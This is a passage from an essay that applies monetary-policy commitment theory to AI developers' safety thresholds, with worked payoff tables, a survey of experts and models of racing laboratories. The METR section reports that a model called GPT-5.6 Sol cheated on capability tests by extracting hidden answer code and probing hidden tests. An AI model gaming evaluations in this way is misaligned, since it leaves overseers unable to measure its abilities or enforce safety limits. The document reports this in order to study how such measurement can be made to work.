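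Woodford's argument suggests looking at emergencies separately. Suppose a developer discovers that criminals have misused its model, and it promises to keep tight restrictions on the model for six months, even if it repairs the fault sooner. A regulator that believes this promise can let the service keep running that day. A month later, with the fault repaired and the regulator's attention elsewhere, the developer would like to lift the restrictions. So a developer may need to commit to its conduct after an incident even if it isn't tempted to cheat in ordinary times.

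Another alternative to a binding promise is to give one's successors a reason to follow the plan. Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey argued in 1983 that a government could do this with taxes by choosing when its debts fall due. Debortoli, Nunes and Yared (2020), in *Optimal Fiscal Policy without Commitment*, show that this works only in some cases. In one version of their model, a tax of 40 percent and a tax of 80 percent leave the government with the same surplus, because people work much less at the higher rate. If the government starts with enough short-term debt, its best plan can be to set later taxes above the revenue-maximising rate, because the expectation of lower consumption in those years reduces the interest rate it pays today. But when those years come, any government would rather raise the same money with the lower tax, whatever debts it has inherited.

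A developer that finishes its safeguards early uses the same strategy as Lucas and Stokey's government, and it might run into the same limit. Early safeguards do little for a promise that is valuable only because of its effect on what other people expect, such as a promise to keep the restrictions on after the repair.

### When cooperation removes a restraint

Rogoff (1985), in *Can International Monetary Cooperation be Counterproductive*, argued that two central banks can make both their countries worse off by agreeing to stop undercutting each other and choose their policies jointly, if each bank still has a commitment problem with its own public.

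Cooperation removes a restraint that comes from the exchange rate. A central bank that expands the money supply alone weakens its currency, which makes imports more expensive and adds to inflation at home. This discourages the bank from trying to raise employment with a surprise expansion. If both banks expand together, the exchange rate doesn't move, so neither bank faces this deterrent. Unions foresee the extra inflation and demand higher wages, so employment ends up no higher than before.

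We can put numbers on this using the two-country model in Carraro and Giavazzi (1988), *Can International Policy Coordination Really Be Counterproductive?* Unions set wages first, and then the central banks choose the money supply. Each bank wants employment to exceed its natural rate by *k*, and puts weight σ on that goal. Let α be the effect of a monetary expansion on prices when both countries expand, and θ the extra effect, through the exchange rate, when only one does. If there are no unexpected shocks and everyone correctly predicts whether the banks will cooperate, prices rise by σk/α when the banks cooperate and by σk/(α + θ) when they act separately. The table uses σ = 1, k = 2 and α = θ = ½.

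| What unions expect, and what happens | Price rise | Employment above its natural rate | Loss to each bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The banks cooperate | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| The banks act separately | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| The banks keep a binding promise of stable prices | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Carraro and Giavazzi nevertheless think that people draw the wrong lesson from Rogoff. Once unions have set wages expecting the banks to act separately, each bank's loss is 8 if the banks act separately and 7.2 if they cooperate. The banks will therefore cooperate, and the unions know it. Acting separately is an equilibrium only if the banks can bind themselves never to cooperate, and banks that could do that would do better to bind themselves to stable prices. A ban on cooperation can also do harm when unexpected shocks hit both countries.

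Their argument assumes that the banks can sign a binding agreement with each other once wages are set. Where that is already possible, they are right that separate action is a poor benchmark. But if no institution yet exists to enforce such agreements, someone has to decide whether to build one, and Rogoff's warning applies to that decision.

The problem also arises outside monetary policy. *Policy Cooperation Among Benevolent Governments May be Undesirable* (Kehoe 1987, published in *The Review of Economic Studies* in 1989) gives a counterexample to the belief that such cooperation is desirable, and connects it with time inconsistency. Taxes on savings show how cooperation can do harm. Two governments that compete for mobile savings keep their taxes low. If they agree on a common rate, savers can't avoid it by moving their savings, and both governments are tempted to tax heavily once people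 have saved. People foresee this and save less.

Cooperation can also be valuable because governments have problems at home. *International Coordination of Fiscal Policy in Limiting Economies* (Kehoe and Chari, 1989) finds that governments can gain from coordination when they cannot remove domestic distortions, such as those from taxes, even if no country is large enough to affect world prices. *Monetary Cooperation during Global Inflation Surges* (Fornaro and Romei, 2026) studies a worldwide shortage of traded goods. Some inflation helps to shift production towards those goods, but each country bears all the harm from its inflation while part of the benefit goes abroad. National central banks may therefore tighten too much, and cooperation would benefit everyone by making them tighten less. So we need to ask what restrains each party now, and whether that restraint is useful.

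These economists weren't writing about AI companies, but the same thing could happen with a pact between developers. Suppose a developer that drops its threshold alone loses some customers to a rival that keeps its own. This lowers its payoff for breaking its promise from 5 to 2. Keeping the promise yields 3, so the developer keeps it. Now suppose the two developers agree to revise their thresholds only by mutual consent. If they relax them together, customers have no stricter company to turn to, so each developer gets 5 by breaking its promise. Outsiders foresee this and stop relying on either developer. The pact would be safer if the developers first bound themselves to the public, or if an outsider also had to consent to any relaxation.

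### Large players who anticipate the rule

The textbook inflation model assumes many wage-setters who each form an expectation about inflation but are too small to influence it. In that setting, a central bank that dislikes inflation more than the public does can partially substitute for a binding rule. Rogoff says another of his 1985 papers introduced the idea of an independent central bank as a solution to time inconsistency.

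A large union is in a different position, because its wage demand can change what the central bank does. If a single union that dislikes both inflation and unemployment demands high wages under a lenient bank, the bank will let prices rise to protect jobs. The union's members then get inflation and no lasting gain in what their wages can buy, so the union has good reason to moderate its demand. A strict bank would hold prices down, giving the members who keep their jobs a real pay rise. The union may accept some unemployment in exchange, which would leave fewer people in work than under the lenient bank.

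Cukierman and Lippi, in *Central Bank Independence, Centralization of Wage Bargaining, Inflation and Unemployment*, model this as a two-stage game in which several unions set wages before the central bank acts. Unions that dislike inflation moderate their wage demands so that the bank will inflate less. Vincenzo Guzzo and Andrés Velasco, in *The Case for a Populist Banker*, find that welfare is highest when the central banker doesn't care about inflation at all. In their model, a stricter bank lowers employment and output where wage bargaining is relatively centralised, and inflation rises at first as the bank becomes stricter, then eventually falls.

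This last result is fragile because it depends on unions bargaining over real wages, meaning wages adjusted for prices, as Lippi shows in *Revisiting the Case for a Populist Central Banker*. If they bargain over wages in money, as the textbook story supposes, the result holds only for a single union that covers everybody. With several unions, inflation rises in proportion to their number, and a banker who ignores inflation may reduce welfare. Cukierman and Dalmazzo (2005), in *Fiscal-Monetary Policy Interactions in the Presence of Unionized Labor Markets*, find that a stricter bank goes with lower unemployment and inflation, for given fiscal policies. These models therefore do not make a general case for lenient central banks, but they show that the effect of strictness can depend on details that the textbook model leaves out, including how many large players there are and what they bargain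 over.

A developer also deals with a few large players, and some of them could respond to a strict threshold in ways that make the public less safe. For example, a government agency might be deciding whether to pay for better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would make it harder to build a biological weapon. If the agency expects the developer to release a dangerous model, it pays for the screening. If the developer has bound itself to hold such models back, the agency may spend the money elsewhere, and the public will be less protected when another company releases one. An ordinary customer's decision has no such effect. This is speculative, and the agency might respond in the opposite way, for instance by using the delay to build the screening system. It would therefore be useful to find out what the few largest players would do under the threshold, since treating them like millions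 of small customers could give the wrong answer.

### Best from whose point of view?

When economists work out what a government should commit to, they usually look for the plan that is best at the start and assume that it binds everyone afterwards. They call this a Ramsey plan. Brendon and Ellison object that this gives the starting date special treatment for no good reason.

An optimal plan for taxing capital, for example, often begins with extremely high rates and moves towards zero. This can happen even if the economy doesn't change, because the first government has no earlier promises to keep and can tax the capital people have already built up, while its successors have to honour the promise of low taxes that encourages people to invest. Brendon and Ellison sum this up as "zero taxes, but not yet". The long run can be much worse in some models of social insurance, where the plan that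 is best at the start eventually drives almost everyone's consumption towards zero while a lucky few prosper, because the prospect of extreme inequality gives people strong incentives early on.

Woodford also says that policy by rule should not aim to enforce a once-and-for-all plan chosen at one point in time. His alternative, which he calls optimality from a timeless perspective, skips the plan's favourable opening and goes straight to the policy that the plan would prescribe in the long run. Brendon and Ellison reply that this long-run policy is usually not good in itself. It makes sense only in exchange for the favourable opening, and there is generally another policy that every decision-maker from then on would prefer.

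Since no plan can be the best at every date, they propose a weaker standard: a plan must never be clearly inferior. In every period, it must deliver what was promised as efficiently as possible, and there must be no other available plan that every decision-maker from that date on would consider better. The invented scores below illustrate the second requirement, assuming later decision-makers can still switch plans.

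| Plan | As judged in year 1 | As judged in year 2 | As judged in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for year 1 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Steady rule | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Discretion | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Everyone prefers the steady rule to discretion. The plan that is best for year 1 scores 10 in that year, so it can't be dismissed then, but from year 2 onwards everyone would prefer the steady rule. Of the three plans, only the steady rule can never be dismissed in this way. It still needs a commitment device, because decision-makers in each year may be tempted to depart from it. It also requires the people in charge in year 1 to give up 2 points. A critic could fairly ask why they should. Brendon and Ellison claim only that there are reasonable doubts about the usual approach, and that governments should therefore have an alternative.

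A developer's version of "zero taxes, but not yet" would be a policy that exempts the model due out next month and sets strict thresholds for all its successors. To apply Brendon and Ellison's standard, managers could ask whether the people running the company in three years would choose the same policy if they were starting afresh. They could also give up one-off exemptions. In Brendon and Ellison's inflation example, a government that has to keep its target constant can raise this year's target only by raising all later ones too. A developer could likewise promise that any risk it accepts for the current model will be acceptable for later models. Outsiders would then rely on the developer less as soon as it relaxed the threshold, so today's managers would bear some of the consequences. This would restrain them only if outsiders' reliance mattered to the company.

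Even if present and future managers agree, the public has no say. The people at risk need a representative among the later decision-makers, such as a regulator whose approval the company must obtain at each review.

New information is a further problem for a plan tied to its starting date. Brendon and Ellison imagine a government that learns, 60 periods into its plan, that the economy doesn't work as it had assumed. It could start again with a new plan, but if the news is trivial, that looks like breaking the promise. It could try to follow the plan it would have made at the outset had it known, but that is artificial and may no longer be possible. Or it could carry on regardless, which is surely undesirable. A developer would face the same choice if researchers found, a year after it published its threshold, that its biological test greatly exaggerated the danger. If it had instead committed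 to a principle that each year's managers could defend, they could apply it to the new evidence and choose a new threshold. But they would also find it easier to describe an inconvenient test result as new evidence.

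## Third question: how rigid should the threshold be, and where should it sit?

A developer that can never revise its threshold must follow it even when the test is faulty, but outsiders can't rely much on a threshold that the developer can revise freely. Economists call this a trade-off between credibility and flexibility. The right balance depends mostly on who can tell that circumstances have changed and how often the test gives a false alarm.

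### What an override should cost

Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, treat the strength of a commitment as a government's choice. A stronger commitment to an exchange rate makes it more damaging for the government to deviate later, which they see as a key reason policymakers hold back from strong commitments.

In the same year, the political economist Susanne Lohmann analysed a central bank with an escape clause. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This keeps average inflation low, but the banker does too little to protect output when a shock hits. The government can therefore dismiss the banker, at a cost to itself.

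Suppose the government would lose 5 by dismissing the banker. In a mild recession, her policy leaves the government 3 worse off than its own policy would, so it keeps her. In a severe recession the gap would be 12, and the government would dismiss her. She foresees this and eases her policy until the gap is only 5. The government gets help in the worst recessions without dismissing her, and the public can still count on low inflation in ordinary years. The banker would have to do what the government wanted every time if dismissing her involved no loss, and she would never give way if the loss were 50.

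A developer could copy this by letting a strict safety officer decide on releases and allowing the board to overrule the officer only if it publishes its reasons and forfeits a deposit. The board wouldn't forfeit the deposit to release a model two weeks early, but it might if the model were urgently needed to repair a flaw in widely used software.

Overriding the threshold has to carry a real penalty, and the size of that penalty may depend on the audience. Lohmann later observed that some scholars in effect assume that overriding a monetary institution carries an infinite political penalty, while others assume it carries none. In her account, some breaches destroy an institution's credibility, and others go unpunished because nobody cares enough to make a fuss. Similarly, a developer might face no penalty for an override that it mentions deep in a technical document, but a severe one for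 an override that makes its researchers resign. The override clause can also bring about the failure it provides for, if people expect the developer to use it and act accordingly.

### When a simple cap is enough

Lohmann's government can recognise a severe recession. But a central bank may know things about the economy that nobody else does, just as a developer knows more than outsiders about its unreleased model. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) ask how much freedom such a bank should have.

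Their model resembles Barro and Gordon's, except that after people set their wages, the bank learns something nobody else can observe, such as how harmful inflation would be at that moment. Society would like the bank to use this information, but the bank is tempted to claim in every period that conditions justify a stimulus.

Athey and colleagues show that, for a broad class of economies, society can do no better than to cap inflation by law and let the central bank choose any rate below the cap. A more complicated rule, in which each period's permitted inflation depends on everything the bank has reported before, would not improve on this.

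Their benchmark example has the loss function

L = ½(U + x − μ)² + ½(μ − θ)²,

where U is the natural rate of unemployment, x is expected inflation, μ is actual inflation, and θ is the bank's private information. The first term is the harm from unemployment, which surprise inflation reduces. The second is the harm from inflation that differs from θ, the rate that would suit the period best if unemployment were no concern. A higher U makes a surprise more tempting. The table works out the case where U is 3 and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −8 and 8.

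| Arrangement | Average inflation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 3 | 14.3 |
| Inflation fixed at zero | 0 | 15.2 |
| Best cap, which is 2 | 1 | 12.0 |
| Best commitment if everyone could observe θ | 0 | 9.8 |

Full discretion is better than the rigid rule here because the bank's information does slightly more good than the temptation does harm. The cap is better than both, and it constrains the bank in half of all periods. If U falls to 1, the best cap rises to about 3.2 and constrains the bank about a fifth of the time. If U is 5, the best cap falls to about 1.1 and constrains the bank nearly three quarters of the time. If U is 8, the best cap is zero, which leaves the bank no discretion.

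A cap on inflation works because a central bank is tempted only to create too much inflation, not too little. A bank that wants less inflation than the cap allows gains nothing by lying about its reasons, so society can safely let it act on what it knows.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) find a similar pattern for personal savings in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*. People want to keep their options open because they expect to learn more about their own needs, but they also expect to be tempted to overspend. The best plan always includes a minimum level of saving. Under certain conditions, that minimum is the only rule needed, and people can choose freely above it. Amador and colleagues add that their analysis is also relevant to externalities, which matters for AI because a commercial developer, unlike the bank in Athey and colleagues' model, does not share society's objective.

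A safety threshold is a cap of this kind. The developer uses its own judgement on models below the threshold and has no discretion above it. The developer is also tempted mainly to release models too early, since few people worry that a company will secretly delay a harmless product. A promise can therefore leave the developer free to handle weaker models as it likes.

The analogy needs care because Athey and colleagues assume that what the bank learns in one period is unrelated to what it learns in the next, and that the distribution of that information meets a technical condition. When the condition fails, the best rule can depend on the bank's past reports. A developer's private information probably persists, because a model that is dangerous in March is still dangerous in April. Halac and Yared study persistent shocks in government budgets. Waki, Dennis and Fujiwara, in *The Optimal Degree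 of Discretion in Monetary Policy in a New Keynesian Model with Private Information*, study an economy in which expected future inflation affects prices today. They find that an inflation target that depends on past events can do as well as the best possible mechanism. By extension, a developer that has twice explained away a bad test result might deserve a stricter limit the third time.

Second, outsiders can learn more. Athey and colleagues report that earlier economists considered it settled that a bank with no private information should have no discretion, because a rule can specify what to do in each situation that everybody can observe. An auditor with full access to a model would move AI policy closer to that case. The promise could then specify how to respond to evidence, rather than leaving that decision to the developer.

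### False alarms in the reliance game

The payoffs in the reliance game (3 to each side if the developer keeps its promise, 5 to the developer and −4 to outsiders if it doesn't) apply only when the danger is real. Suppose that with probability *q* the test has wrongly flagged a harmless model as dangerous. If the developer holds this model back, it loses 6 in business, and outsiders lose 3 because they go without a useful product. If it releases the model, it gains 4 and outsiders gain 3.

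A rigid rule holds the model back in both cases, so the expected total is

6(1 − q) − 9q = 6 − 15q.

This is better than the 0 that both sides get without reliance only if *q* is below 0.4. The developer's own share is 3 − 9*q*, so it will make the promise voluntarily only if *q* is below one third. If 35 percent of alarms are false, the rigid promise would raise the total by 0.75, but the developer would refuse. Outsiders, whose share is 3 − 6*q*, would gain 0.9 and could pay the developer enough to accept.

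With an escape clause, an independent assessor who can tell a false alarm from a real danger permits release only if the alarm is false. This raises the total to 6 + *q*, a gain of 16*q*, or 3.2 if a fifth of alarms are false. Paying the assessor anything up to that gain would be worthwhile. The developer now volunteers at any *q*, because its own share is 3 + *q*.

If the developer itself decides whether the alarm was false, it will say it was every time, since it does better by releasing in both cases. Outsiders then expect 3*q* − 4(1 − *q*), which is negative when *q* is below 4/7. In that case they stop relying on the promise, and everyone gets 0.

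| Share of alarms that are false | Rigid rule | Clause with a reliable assessor | Clause the developer can abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 6.1 | 0 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0 |
| 35% | 0.75 (the developer refuses) | 6.35 | 0 |
| 45% | −0.75 (the developer refuses) | 6.45 | 0 |

Real assessors make mistakes, and the tolerable error rate depends on how common false alarms are. Suppose the assessor recognises every false alarm but also lets through a fraction *e* of the real dangers. With 20 percent false alarms, the total is 6.2 − 4*e*. Outsiders keep relying on the promise until *e* reaches about 54 percent, and the clause beats the rigid rule up to that point. With 5 percent false alarms, the rigid rule yields 5.25, and the clause improves on it only if *e* is below about 17 percent. A developer with an accurate test should therefore accept a very strict assessor or have no clause.

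Some conditions are also easier for an assessor to verify than others. Outsiders can rerun a biology test on a model they have access to. Some companies have written clauses tied to a rival's progress, which outsiders would find much harder to verify because the rival holds the evidence.

### Where to put the trigger

A threshold can be firm and still be in the wrong place. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs society 10, that pausing a harmless one costs 1, and that *p* is the probability of danger given the test results. Releasing has an expected cost of 10*p* and pausing has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Society should therefore pause when

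10p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/11, or about 9 percent.

A decision-maker who counts only a third of the harm assigns a loss of 3.33 to a missed danger and waits to act until the probability of danger reaches 23 percent. The promise makes a difference only when the probability lies between the lower threshold, which counts all of the harm, and 23 percent.

| Probability of danger | Best for society | The developer's own choice | Gain from a binding trigger at 9% |
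|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Release | Release | 0 |
| 15% | Pause | Release | 0.65 |
| 20% | Pause | Release | 1.2 |
| 30% | Pause | Pause | 0 |

If the developer offers to pause at 25 percent, it is promising something it would do anyway. A trigger at 3 percent is too low, because it would force a pause at 5 percent, when pausing gives up 0.95 on average to prevent an expected loss of only 0.5. One way to judge a proposed threshold is to ask for a plausible test result at which the developer would have to pause but would prefer not to.

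With a trigger at 9 percent, about ten alarms in eleven are false when the estimate is just above the trigger. A false-alarm rate of only 40 percent was enough to ruin the rigid rule in the reliance game, but the stakes there were different. In that game, wrongly holding a harmless model lowers the two sides' combined payoff by 16 compared with releasing it, while wrongly releasing a dangerous one lowers it by 5. In the trigger calculation, wrongly releasing a dangerous model is the worse error. The reliance game probably suits a promise with moderate commercial stakes, and the trigger calculation suits a possible pandemic. So a complaint that a safety test often gives false alarms is incomplete without an estimate of the harm from each kind of error.

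For a catastrophe, a ratio of 10 to 1 may be far too low. If a missed danger does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the trigger falls to about a 0.1 percent chance of danger, and no existing test can distinguish a model with that chance of being dangerous from one with a 1 percent chance.

A staged response reduces the loss from setting the trigger low. Suppose a further test causes a loss of 0.2, including the delay, and settles the question. At a 15 percent probability of danger, the average loss is 1.5 from releasing and 0.85 from pausing, so testing is by far the best choice. It remains the best choice at any probability between 2 and 80 percent. A less conclusive test would be less valuable, but the first trigger can still be set well below the probability that justifies a long pause, provided that it only commits the developer to investigate further.

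### A ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

A trigger determines when a developer must stop, but not how long it may have to wait. The public wants the danger kept low, while the developer, and perhaps its government, wants a delay short enough that a rival cannot overtake it. Gan models a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline for development, and asks whether a regulator can guarantee both before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. The guarantee has to hold at every level of productivity that the regulator can't rule out.

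In the model, safety knowledge *S* multiplies the hazard of every later model by e^(−S). Let *h* be the final model's monthly hazard without that knowledge, *c* the ceiling, *r* the fastest rate at which research can add to *S*, and *a* its productivity relative to the level that fits the scenario. The laboratory needs *S* to reach ln(*h*/*c*), so the work takes at least

ln(h/c) / (a × r) months.

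In Gan's scenario, the hazard has to halve nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months when *a* is 1, which gives the minimum of 17.2 months. The halvings fit into the 30 months available only if *a* is at least 0.57. Pausing at a different time doesn't help, because the knowledge must exist before the final model does. If the regulator can't rule out that safety research is almost useless, it can't guarantee any ceiling below the final model's unprotected hazard.

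The figure of 0.57 is generous, since it leaves no computing power for building the models. Gan therefore examines a policy called learn-then-replay, in which the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research for up to a year. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, delayed by the time it spent on that research.

Growing computing power makes this feasible. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a laboratory that starts a year late has four times as much at each stage. It can repeat the original research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. With this version of the policy, the laboratory can keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results neither provide a policy that would work nor rule one out.

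| Policy | Productivity needed to keep both promises | Catastrophe risk at the fitted productivity | Customer services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | 0% |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then share spare computing power with customers | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to the usual 5% share for safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |

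At a productivity of 0.69, the policy in the second row leaves a risk of 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent over five years, and the timing is a severe problem because they receive nothing for the first 30 months. A company that depends on revenue from its models would struggle to survive that period without outside money. With better evidence about productivity, a regulator could provide the guarantee at a much smaller loss to customers. If it could rule out anything below the fitted value, it could choose the third row, and customers would lose about a third as much.

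The ceiling alone is a weak guarantee against catastrophe. It allows a combined hazard of 4.92 percent a month for the three leading companies, which would produce a 77 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasted 30 months. The simulated risk is low because the hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time. Gan notes that a limit on the total hazard over the whole period would restrict the probability of catastrophe directly.

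The scenario also gives a reason to act early. At full speed, development takes 18 months, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three. A month's pause at the start reduces the total risk because the knowledge gained makes all later development safer. With the usual amount of safety research, a pause that starts after about month 16 increases the risk, because the laboratory is already running a dangerous model and little development remains to benefit from the research. A threshold that only a nearly finished system can reach may therefore come too late to help. Early research has less of an advantage if its lessons don't carry over to stronger models. If half the knowledge is lost, learn-then-replay needs about 2.2 times the minimum productivity.

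These magnitudes, including the 75 percent risk and the 18 months, come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan says they are not estimates. Gan also cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk doesn't change the productivity bounds, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. Gan assumes that assessors can measure the hazard accurately and that the laboratory obeys, which is a more serious weakness for practical use.

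Rigidity may do less harm in other kinds of promise. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), compares rules that fix the shares of computing power before anyone knows how safety research works with rules chosen after finding out. Committing early does little harm in the cases tested, unless safety work also makes the models more capable. In that case, learning about the side effect changes which allocations are feasible for the regulator.

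### A limit that moves with the evidence

In Gan's model, the regulator fixes its rule before it learns how productive safety research is. Koh and Sanguanmoo let the regulator keep learning, and their adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a firm may scale up in each period, changes as the regulator learns.

The cap works even if the firm knows more than the regulator, because the firm is biased only toward going too fast. It gives less weight to harms than society does, or more weight to gains, so if it sees enough danger to go slower than the cap allows, society has at least as much reason to want the slower pace.

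The argument also works if waiting gives people time to fix the technology's dangers as well as learn about them. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a dangerous technology becomes safe at some rate, which may be slower when the technology is already widely used. The regulator has to recalculate the caps, but a speed limit is still the best policy.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper of theirs, reaches a related result for a regulator that learns as the technology develops. The robust policy combines a fixed tax with a hard quota that adapts to what the regulator has learned. If the regulator learns nothing, the quota never changes. A permanently fixed threshold is thus the right policy for a regulator who expects to learn nothing, but AI regulators can expect to learn more as the technology develops.

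Athey and colleagues also recommend a cap, but theirs has to be law, because wage-setters act on the inflation they expect and a central bank that could raise its own cap would lose the benefit of having one. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator can revise its cap freely, because nobody outside the firm in their model acts on expectations of later policy. A developer's threshold resembles both cases, since the evidence about danger keeps changing and some outsiders rely on the promise. A reasonable compromise is to fix who may move the threshold and what evidence they need, and to let the number change. The developer should not be the one to move it, because it is tempted to raise it, as the bank is.

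### When nobody can read the gauge

All these designs depend on measurements, and experts doubt that the measurements are good enough. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) questioned 166 specialists in the autumn of 2024 for their *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and not everyone answered every question.

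| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| A system that exceeds a risk threshold needs more scrutiny before deployment | 1.49 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| The limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
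| Thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law | 1.20 |
| Companies should pause if they exceed a capability threshold and lack adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
| Estimates of risk are too unreliable for a strict decision rule | 0.00 |

Survey respondents averaged exactly zero on the strict rule, which could reflect indifference or a split between firm supporters and firm opponents. They were much more comfortable with a threshold that triggers further investigation, which fits the case for a staged response. They also wanted thresholds to be enforceable (1.46) and "future-proof" (1.47), meaning frequently updated. Schuett and colleagues call for caution in interpreting the results, and respondents were never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea.

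In June 2026, METR ran into the measurement problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model by its 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

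METR (2026) found that the result depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. If a developer had promised to pause at a time horizon of 40 hours, Sol would have triggered the pause under two of the scoring methods but not under the standard one. Publishing the scoring method beforehand would have stopped the developer from choosing a convenient one afterwards, but it would not have shown which figure was most accurate. Counting cheating as failure could understate what a model can do, because a model that cheats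 on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. The test therefore didn't provide an upper bound on Sol's ability, which a threshold requires.

Besides cheating, the shortage of long tasks was a problem. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection are 16 hours or longer, so a few results can greatly change the estimate of a long time horizon. A threshold written in 2024 around a good test could easily still be in force after models have become too capable for that test to measure well.

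METR still judged that Sol was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. That may well be right, but it is an expert judgement, and a pre-registered threshold was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary. METR also discloses that OpenAI reviewed its post before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that drew on confidential information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

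A threshold therefore needs a rule for tests that give no usable result. A starting point is to compare the trigger with the chance of danger people estimated before the test, since the test has not changed that estimate. Under a 9 percent trigger, the developer could go ahead if the estimate was 5 percent but should wait if it was 15 percent. Someone other than the developer should record the estimate before the test, or the developer will be tempted to understate it afterwards.

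The promise could instead treat an inconclusive test result as crossing the threshold. This would cause more false alarms and penalise a developer for flaws in a test it may not have designed. But it would also give the developer a reason to pay for harder tasks and better detection of cheating before its next model is ready, whereas counting an inconclusive result as a pass gives it a reason to leave the test as it is.

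## Fourth question: will rivals slow down or speed up?

A developer's threshold restrains only that developer. Its rivals will also see the promise, and their response may affect public safety more than the promise itself. The reliance game did not include rivals, so we need another game.

Suppose developers A and B each choose between racing and pacing. The figures are invented profits.

| | B paces | B races |
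|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B paces, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pacing. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which they end up with 2 each when they could have had 4.

Now suppose A binds itself to pace. B believes the promise and still prefers 5 to 4, so B races and A gets 0. Making the promise more credible doesn't help, because B only becomes surer that it can race unopposed.

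A small change to the payoffs reverses this result. If racing against a pacing rival is worth 3 instead of 5, perhaps because customers distrust the only company that skipped its safeguards, B will pace once it knows that A will. A's promise then raises each company's profit from 2 to 4. Anyone recommending a unilateral commitment should therefore first estimate what a rival would gain by racing alone.

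As before, a promise that hurts A can still benefit the public. If each racing developer causes an expected harm of 3 to everyone else and a pacing developer causes none, A's promise in the original game raises welfare from −2 to 2. The promise lowers welfare only if B speeds up so much that the expected harm it causes exceeds 7.

A could instead make a binding conditional commitment to do whatever B does. B would then be choosing between 4 and 2, so it would pace. This works only if A can see what B is doing and respond before B has a decisive lead. A common rule produces the same outcome without A having to watch B, but someone has to enforce it.

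### Matching a rival or filling the gap

Companies can also slow down or speed up by degrees. Suppose A and B both develop at a speed of 50, and the danger from each is the square of its speed, for a total of 5,000. A then binds itself to a speed of 30.

| B's response | B's speed | Combined speed | Total danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows by half as much as A | 40 | 70 | 2,500 |
| Does nothing | 50 | 80 | 3,400 |
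| Speeds up by half as much as A slowed | 60 | 90 | 4,500 |
| Speeds up by 80 percent as much | 66 | 96 | 5,256 |

In the last row, the two companies are slower on average but more dangerous in total.

B might slow down too if it was hurrying mainly because it feared being beaten. It might speed up if A's restraint gives it a realistic chance of winning for the first time, or makes customers, engineers and chips available to it.

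Each company gains when the other slows down. If its rival matches its pace, A can get the rival to slow down by promising to slow down itself. If the rival instead speeds up when A slows down and slows down when A speeds up, A gets the same benefit by promising to go *faster*, for instance by signing data-centre contracts it can't cancel. The power to make binding promises would then intensify the race.

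### What a racing laboratory counts

Gan works out these incentives in the November 2026 preprint on prizes and shared hazard. In the model, N laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. They keep that share throughout a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory also spends 5 percent on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

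A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stood to gain. Otherwise, each keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a commercial prize worth Π. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the prize against any one rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a laboratory a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins with a probability of 55 percent instead of 33.

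Suppose there are N laboratories, and let V be the fall in cumulative hazard if every laboratory takes one month longer. If only one takes the extra month, the hazard falls by V/N. All N laboratories benefit, but the one that delays counts only the protection of its own stake, which is 1/N of the benefit to the industry.

Against this, the laboratory keeps the full gain from arriving a month sooner. It receives its money earlier, which is worth the monthly discount rate, r. Its chance of the prize also improves, which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories could win between them. It accepts the delay only if

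V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N, which means V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

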